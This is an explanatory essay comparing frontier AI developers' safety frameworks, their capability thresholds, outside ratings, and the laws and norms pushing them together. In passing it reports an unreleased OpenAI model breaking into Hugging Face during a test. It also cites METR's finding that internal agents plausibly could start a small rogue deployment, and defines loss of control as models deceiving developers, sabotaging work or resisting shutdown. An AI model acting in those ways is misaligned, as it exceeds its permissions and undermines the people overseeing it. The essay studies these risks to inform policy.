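# Standardised or context-dependent safety frameworks at frontier AI developers

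## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what could it mean to standardise them?

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and reduce severe risks from their models. Severe risks are risks of very large-scale harm. Anthropic (2023), which wrote the first such policy, had in mind harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

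A frontier safety framework is a developer's standing procedure for finding dangerous new abilities in its AI models and deciding what to do about them. Developers can't test a model against a known list of faults, as a carmaker can with a new car, because training can give a model abilities that nobody planned. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic compared this to each new model of car having some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost.

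The frameworks have come to share an outline, and companies and governments now want to agree on common standards. Whether they should depends a good deal on what the standards would specify, which is easier to see once it is clear how a framework works.

### The risks in question

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers that appeared most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Many frameworks group chemical weapons with biological ones. The main worry with these weapons is that a model could coach a novice, perhaps someone with an undergraduate science degree, past the points where amateurs normally fail. Another is that a model could help an expert make something worse than any existing agent. For cyberattack, the worry is that a model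 could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them with no person guiding the steps.

Automated AI research is on the list because it could cause harm indirectly. A company whose models did the work of its researchers might progress so fast that the other dangers arose before the protections against them were ready. Loss of control, the remaining large category, covers models that deceive their developers, sabotage their work or resist shutdown.

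### From threat model to decision

To address the risk that a novice could use its AI model to make a biological weapon, a company begins with a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to the harm. In this case, a person with some laboratory training wants to produce a known pathogen, gets stuck on obtaining and growing it, and asks the model for help. The company then uses this path to set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards.

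In the version of its framework that METR compared, OpenAI had two thresholds for each risk. A model reached "High" in biology if it gave a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reached "Critical" if it let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without a person once connected to laboratory equipment. The framework called for safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical.

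The company then has to find out whether the model has the ability, which requires trying to bring it out. A model that declines every question about pathogens may still know the answers, and a clever user or someone who stole the model could extract them. In 2023, Anthropic therefore counted a model as dangerous if extra training and tooling worth less than 1% of the original training cost would give it the ability. Companies typically test during training, before release and after release.

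A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and others guard against misuse by people with ordinary access to the model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safeguards against novice-made weapons include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find a way round the defences, and security controls. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it to some users only, hold it back until the safeguards are good enough, or stop training.

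OpenAI went through much of this sequence in public in the summer of 2026, over cyberattack capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet it. By then, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold and made a new form of monitoring compulsory, which required roughly 20% more computing. Constantin also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. Monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what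 it could do, which shows that the later steps of a framework depend on someone judging correctly, early on, which models need monitoring.

### A short history

The idea came from ARC Evals, the research group since renamed METR, and Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety measures. The company admitted to "building the airplane while flying it", since the models in the higher AI levels did not yet exist, unlike the germs in the highest biosafety levels.

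In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running index, lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had still not published one.

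In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company had concluded that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, but some of the more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights against very capable attackers, became recommendations for the whole industry.

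### Five things a standard could fix

Standardisation means that several organisations follow the same rule, measure, procedure or structure. Context-dependent practice is deliberately adapted to each organisation's circumstances. The two can be combined by setting a common minimum that every company must meet and letting practice vary beyond it. People who call for standards at frontier developers may want to standardise any of five things: the acceptable level of risk, the way to measure it, the safeguards, the internal organisation (who decides and who checks), and what the company discloses. Two companies can match on some of these and differ on others.

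Suppose two frontier developers finish training models of about equal ability in the same month. One has several thousand employees and sells a chatbot to the public, while the other has two hundred and lets anyone download its model's weights. Early signs suggest that each model might help a novice make a known biological weapon.

**Acceptable risk.** Both companies set the same limit, which rules out release if a novice with the model is more than one and a half times as likely to succeed as a novice without it. This limit is crude because it leaves out how many people would try and how many would die. Real frameworks are seldom even this specific. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it, so the limit is often implicit in how a company responds.

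Developers have also used different baselines for comparison. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, a baseline that can rise as public tools improve. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, arguing that a rival's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable.

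**Measurement.** Even with the same limit, the two companies can reach opposite conclusions if they measure differently. The large one recruits volunteers, gives half of them the model, and has biologists grade their laboratory plans. Among those with the model, 12% produce a workable plan, compared with 6% of the rest. The ratio is two, which puts the model over the limit. The small company gives its model a written virology exam. The model scores below the average expert, so the company concludes that a novice would gain little from it.

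Now suppose both companies run the volunteer trial and find a ratio of two, but the small company's limit is three. They agree on the results but reach different decisions about the release. Real measures differ at least as much as the ones in this example. Anthropic has run trials with novices, according to METR, whereas xAI's criterion for biology and chemistry was that its system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That criterion measures how well the system refuses rather than what it knows.

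**Safeguards.** Suppose the companies agree on the limit and the trial, and both models fail the trial. The large company puts a classifier between its users and the model. The small one gains nothing from a classifier, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. Training the model to forget what it knows about biology would not help much either, because Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples of further training undid such forgetting. Filtering the dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, but the company would have to train the model again.

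A rule requiring every frontier developer to run a classifier would therefore protect the public in one company's case but do almost nothing in the other's. A rule requiring the safeguarded model to pass the volunteer trial, tested in the form outsiders can obtain, would apply to both companies and let each decide how to meet it.

**Internal organisation.** The large company sends the trial results through a safety department, a committee and the board, with a written procedure for each step. At the small one, the head of research runs the trial and tells the chief executive the results in person. The two companies differ greatly in what researchers call formalisation, the extent to which written rules govern the work. Both could still follow a rule that whoever runs the trial may not decide on the release. The small company's arrangement satisfies that rule, although a head of research who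 built the model is hardly neutral.

Arrangements vary in practice too. OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, that makes recommendations to company leaders, and a board committee that can delay a release. Anthropic gives part of the checking to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

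**Disclosure.** Both companies could fill in the same public form, stating which trial they ran, what it found, which limit and safeguards applied, and who signed off. Alternatively, the large company could publish its trial in full while the small one withholds laboratory details that might help an attacker. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but companies should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. Disclosure can be standardised even if nothing else is, which would let outsiders see how much the companies differ in other areas.

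A standard can also prescribe the form of an answer and leave the content to the developer. The main example is the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear engineering have long relied on safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation to become a requirement before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, with full safety cases as a distant aim. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic likewise asks each developer for a "strong argument" rather than particular tests. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

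### The two positions

The case for uniform practice starts from the fact that one developer's model could cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that also kills the customers of more careful developers. Precautions also take time, so a company that takes them may lose ground to one that does not. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that picks its own limit, test and reviewers is also judging its own safety, and nobody outside can compare results from incompatible tests. In a comment in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, hoped that the Seoul commitments would speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. By late 2026 some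 developers wanted more than that. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with methods compatible enough for one country to recognise another's results.

The case for context-dependent practice is that nobody yet knows which practices work, so a common rule could spread a mistake to every developer. Rules also go out of date. OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. It could start rewriting at once, whereas an international standard would probably have taken far longer to change. The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were glad to drop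 some old requirements, which they thought had distorted the company's safety work. Bengio and colleagues grant that variety makes coordination harder, but think it may reveal which approaches are most effective. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that waiting could leave society exposed. It sets out an approach in which the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

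Contingency theory, a school of research on organisations that took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, is a more general version of this second position. Its proponents argue that the best way to organise depends on circumstances such as size and uncertainty, which they call contingencies. They say an organisation does well when its structure matches its contingencies, and they call this match fit. If they are right, a single structure for all frontier developers would suit some of them badly, but that would not settle how much risk any developer should be allowed to impose on the public.

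## How similar are the companies' frameworks today?

The companies' frameworks are already partly uniform. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the company will test its models, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development. Full capability elicitation, meaning tests designed not to underestimate what a model can do, is the least common element and appears in seven.

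By METR's counts, the twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements (nine each), or 82%. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, have all nine. Among the companies with the most capable models, the main exception is xAI, whose framework has six. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA account for 13 of the 19 missing elements. Cohere's framework, for example, deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and has no capability thresholds.

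METR recorded whether each framework covers a topic, however briefly, so Amazon and xAI both count as covering the security of model weights. Amazon's framework covers it in nearly three pages and names the encryption standards the company uses. xAI's has a few lines, which amount to an assurance that the company's security would stop a motivated thief without state backing.

### Topics covered and promises made

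In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies much more harshly. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and they took their 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework leaves the matter out, 25% for partial coverage and 100% only for exemplary coverage. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

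Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies had on each criterion.

| Company | METR's elements present (of 9) | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
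| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The 82% and the 18% are compatible because METR counted the topics that companies cover, while Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies commit to doing about them. For example, METR found that nine frameworks cover the timing of tests, yet seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to regular tests. At least four companies must therefore discuss timing without committing to much of a schedule. Naver, which has only five of METR's elements, scored 90% for this commitment because it promises a test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Similarly, all twelve companies address accountability, but seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

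A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, well above Anthropic's 34%, so the strongest commitments must be spread across companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues counted as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). For example, G42 promises annual external audits, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. A standard built from the best existing commitments would require more of every company than it has promised so far, but nothing that no company has promised. It would not necessarily be a good standard. Stelling and colleagues point out that a practice may not work as well at another company, and that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easy to make because they face less pressure to act on them.

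Companies could borrow more from each other in governance than in risk analysis. Combining their best governance provisions would give a score of 75%, while the median company scores 20%. In risk analysis, the figures are 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy risk committees and auditors from banking or nuclear power, but that good methods for setting and measuring acceptable risk from AI may not exist yet. If so, a governance standard could build on known practice, while a risk analysis standard would have to wait for research or rely on crude methods.

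The companies' frameworks also have similar gaps. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. None states its acceptable risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

These scores have serious limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents, so a company can do well while breaking its promises, or badly because its framework is thin even though its staff are careful. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public account of a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A company could also score well for a capability threshold set far too high to catch anything. The scoring took judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Small differences in rank probably mean little.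 Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% on a broader set of evidence. I trust the general finding that similar outlines contain very unequal commitments more than I trust the order of the companies.

### One model, five thresholds

Differences in how companies word their capability thresholds matter a great deal, because a model's class determines which safeguards it needs. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the Microsoft framework that METR quoted in December 2025 all have a threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. They differ over who receives the help, what that person could do with it, and what baseline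 they compare it with.

| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | What it lets them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not specified |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
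| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at "severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, High | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Carry out complex work towards known weapons of medium impact | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI |
| Microsoft, High | People of medium skill, such as those with a science education | Develop and deliver known weapons | Not specified |

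Suppose a model helps a chemistry graduate make a known agent that could kill dozens of people but not thousands. Microsoft would classify the model as High, since its wording sets no minimum number of deaths. The model probably falls below Anthropic's threshold, because the company uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It probably also falls below Google DeepMind's critical level, but it might reach the lower "tracked" level, which the company added in April 2026 for "significant but not severe harm". Both levels require an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and the critical level also requires a safety case. OpenAI's wording covers any known threat, although the company elsewhere defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta's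 classification depends on what the company means by "medium-impact".

Microsoft and OpenAI would classify a model differently if it could coach someone with no scientific training through the whole process of making a known pathogen. Microsoft would rate it Critical, its top class, because it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI would rate it only High, because its Critical class requires either a highly dangerous new threat or a process that runs without people.

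The companies differ most on how they treat help for experts. For example, a model might save a well-funded team of specialists a year of work on a new and dangerous pathogen, but be unable to replace any of them. Microsoft would class this model as at least High, because it gives experts meaningful help with a new threat. Meta would probably class it as High too, since one of Meta's scenarios is a group with extensive resources that can "meaningfully accelerate" such work. The model would not meet Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which applies only if a model can stand in for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. It might well have met Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which covered substantial acceleration of a state's weapons programme. Google DeepMind's critical level covers actors with low to medium resources, so help for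 a well-funded team doesn't count towards it. OpenAI's classification would depend on whether saving a year is enough to "enable" the experts.

These readings are based on short passages, and the companies' own experts might agree more often than their documents do. But an outsider who knew exactly what this model could do still could not work out how all five companies would classify it.

Companies also differ in what their assigned classes describe. At OpenAI, High describes what a model can do, and the label stays when the company adds safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives a rating of "moderate or lower risk" after taking safeguards into account. On a virology test in that report, Meta's model scored 51.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9. On a broader test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, all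 three scored between 88 and 91. A "moderate or lower" rating from Meta and a "High" from another company therefore don't show, on their own, that one model knows much less than the other.

### Numbers and judgement

Most companies describe their thresholds in words and leave the classification to experts. METR singled out xAI and Magic, a small company that builds coding models, for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Besides its limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, xAI accepts a model for release only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Magic also uses numbers to describe dangerous cyber abilities. One example is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

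Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science is still developing. Meta picks tests for each model according to that model's abilities and the latest research, rather than using a fixed set. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies scores of 10% or less for quantitative thresholds.

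Numbers are easier to check than words, but they only make two companies comparable if both run the same test. xAI built its biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for internal use, so another developer can't easily repeat it. The MASK honesty test is easier to share, but xAI's limit of one lie in two is very lenient. A company can also withdraw a number. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. The final framework, published that August, left them out. Outsiders could at least see this change, unlike a change in an expert's private judgement.

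Companies have moved in both directions on how exactly they define dangerous acceleration of AI research. In September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped a doubling of the pace of AI progress as its example of "substantially accelerating" AI research, and it now compares progress with "historical rates". Anthropic now has a more exact definition than most. Its threshold is met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, or if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

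Companies also have to decide what to do when the tests leave them unsure. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, before the company had decided how to classify Astra, it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In February, Anthropic had faced similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It decided that the model was below the threshold, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Both companies took extra precautions, but two decisions about different dangers don't establish a general policy at either. Still, two companies with identical thresholds could class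 the same model differently if one required proof that it was dangerous and the other required proof that it was not.

### What changed in 2026

Some of the documents that METR and SaferAI compared have since changed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Meta replaced its framework in 2026. In August of that year, OpenAI was still applying the Critical threshold from its 2025 framework to Astra.

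Some of the revisions make the companies' frameworks more similar. Meta's first framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and the new one adds loss of control. Meta's thresholds also used to depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model could fall below them if another model offered the same help. The High class now includes any model whose release could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which is closer to the wording at OpenAI and Microsoft. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two ways a model can qualify for Meta's Critical class. Google DeepMind's new tracked levels also bring its framework closer to the tiers that other companies already had.

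The companies have also grown more alike by promising less. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta's first framework, for example, promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The second framework keeps this sentence but omits "stop development and". The table still makes further development conditional on acceptable risk, so the restriction remains but is stated less plainly. Meta described the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is fair for its wider coverage and more detailed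 reporting.

Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse before it externally releases a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not before it develops the model further. Its security requirements do apply to development, although the company can accept a lower level of security than it recommends, in some cases because of what rivals do. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A recount in late 2026 might still find most of these conditions, because counting topics doesn't show whether a condition has become weaker.

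The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, includes more recent grades for nine companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic got B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C and Meta C-. xAI got D, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral F. The five companies that SaferAI also scored are in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta have swapped places. Their grades range from B- to D, a spread that would be hard to guess from METR's nine elements.

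The index also includes companies that METR and SaferAI left out because they had no framework to compare. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had not kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish one, and Stelling and colleagues noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made that promise. Estimates of how similar the frameworks are therefore leave out some of the companies that differ most from Anthropic or OpenAI. The index's overall grades cover much more than frameworks, and the gap between the top companies hardly changed in the first half of 2026. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F.

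### The same questions for four companies

Companies can go through the same assessment without having identical frameworks. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same questions about the AI agents they use internally. It wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

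METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months as capabilities improved. It assessed each company's situation at a point in time, rather than waiting for a model release, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

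The pilot is the best evidence so far that several frontier developers can be measured in a common way. The four companies had different thresholds and decision processes, but METR could still ask them all the same questions. The agreements gave no company the right to approve the final industry report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

The pilot is much weaker evidence that common measurement will let the public compare companies. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information, and each could redact or anonymise what it had supplied. METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons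 between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. METR wrote a private report for each participant, so it may know much about how the four differ. It thought future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

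## What is pushing the frameworks together?

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways that organisations in the same field become alike. The first is compulsion, in which an organisation is ordered or pressed to change by a government or anyone else it depends on. The second is imitation, in which managers who can't tell what works copy an organisation that seems to be succeeding. The third is shared professional norms, which spread as people with similar training read the same guidance, meet in the same associations and move between the same employers. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become alike even without evidence that the changes made them more efficient.

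Anthropic's first policy came before any law on the subject, so legal requirements can't explain why developers began writing frameworks. Since 2025, though, such requirements have accounted for a growing share of what the frameworks contain.

### What the laws require

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing their approach to ten topics. Eight are common in existing frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards, a review of both before the company deploys a model or uses it widely in-house, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights, response to serious incidents, internal governance, and updates. The ninth is the risk from a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The tenth, as quoted in METR's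 *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

SB 53's requirement on best practices gives professional norms some legal force. If most developers settle on one way of testing for biological risk, every large developer has to explain in its legally required framework how it takes account of such practices. Companies still choose their own thresholds, though the law defines catastrophic risk, roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company must comply with its framework once it is published.

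The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign, and following the Code is a recognised way to meet those duties. METR turned the Code's safety chapter into a template that any company may copy. The imaginary developer in the template always assesses four risks: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation (distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale). For each risk, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one beyond what its models can do now. It describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It also gives outside evaluators access to its models and reviews the framework at least once a year.

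METR points out that the Code's template leaves developers to write their own tiers and safeguards. Two signatories can therefore put very different thresholds under the same heading.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it went well beyond the AI Act. But a year later, Meta's new framework covered loss of control, one of the Code's four risks. The laws may have contributed to this, but so may the run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

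Other American states have followed California. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The main visible difference is the deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and generally fifteen days in California. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues add Illinois to the states with a similar approach. A developer that operates in all three states has little reason to write three frameworks if one meets the requirements of all three.

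### One company, two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, illustrates what the laws have changed. It is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its section on risk covers identification, analysis, acceptance, tiers and safeguards, the same steps as in METR's template. Some of the wording matches too, with both documents describing cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Both were following the Code, which could explain the similarities without OpenAI having copied METR.

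OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new one. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as applying relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy, which can go beyond the law | Meeting legal duties in California and the EU |
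| Severe harm | Death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Threshold for helping novices make known weapons | "High": meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 | "Tier 2": the same test |

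The law lowered the amount of harm that counts as severe and widened the list of risks, but left the weapons threshold unchanged apart from a new label. The oddest entry is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI lists because the Code does. OpenAI gives it no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory", and says that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. A legal requirement can evidently put a topic into a framework before the company has a method to address it.

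Anthropic had already made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary account of what good practice should be, including where that differs from the law.

Keeping two documents lets companies meet a common legal requirement and still experiment in their own policies. But because California holds a company to the framework it publishes under the law, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the promises in that document modest. Bolder promises are then likely to end up in the voluntary policy, where the company can drop them more easily, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

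### Imitation, with some prompting

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Both adopted Anthropic's central idea of capability thresholds. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would copy one another most when they understood their technology poorly, and few companies have understood their own products as poorly as frontier developers did in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly acknowledges this borrowing. It credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies and says OpenAI's approach draws on that proposal.

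Governments were also asking developers for safety policies. UK officials had encouraged frontier developers to publish theirs before the summit at the start of November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* appeared on 27 October, five weeks after Anthropic's policy. The first practice it describes is "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the title of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI therefore had both a rival's example and a government's request. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit.

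The other nine companies that METR compared all published their frameworks after the Seoul summit. By METR's count, four more companies have since joined the sixteen that made the original commitments. A company that writes a framework because it promised two governments it would is responding to pressure, even if it copies a rival's headings to save time. Imitation alone therefore explains rather little of the spread of frameworks after the first few months. It may explain more about their form, since the commitments left companies to decide what a threshold should look like.

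Developers can copy each other in weakening commitments as easily as in making them, and imitation may partly explain why four leading developers weakened their commitments to pause. But competition would push each of them to do so even if none read the others' frameworks.

### Shared norms and the people who carry them

METR has probably done more than any other organisation to spread one idea of what a framework should contain, through its original proposal, its list of common elements and its template. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, gives the companies' safety staff somewhere to agree on methods. OpenAI says that feedback from the forum and other groups informs its risk assessments. It also lists general standards for managing AI risk from the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute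 of Standards and Technology.

Norms spread through people changing jobs as well as through documents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Such moves need not bias anyone, but they mean that the people who write commentary on the laws, company policies and outside critiques increasingly share assumptions about what a good framework looks like.

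Government institutes are also helping to develop shared practices. In July 2026, a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on how to evaluate advanced AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, the UK institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work out better practices with the companies and expects that these could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

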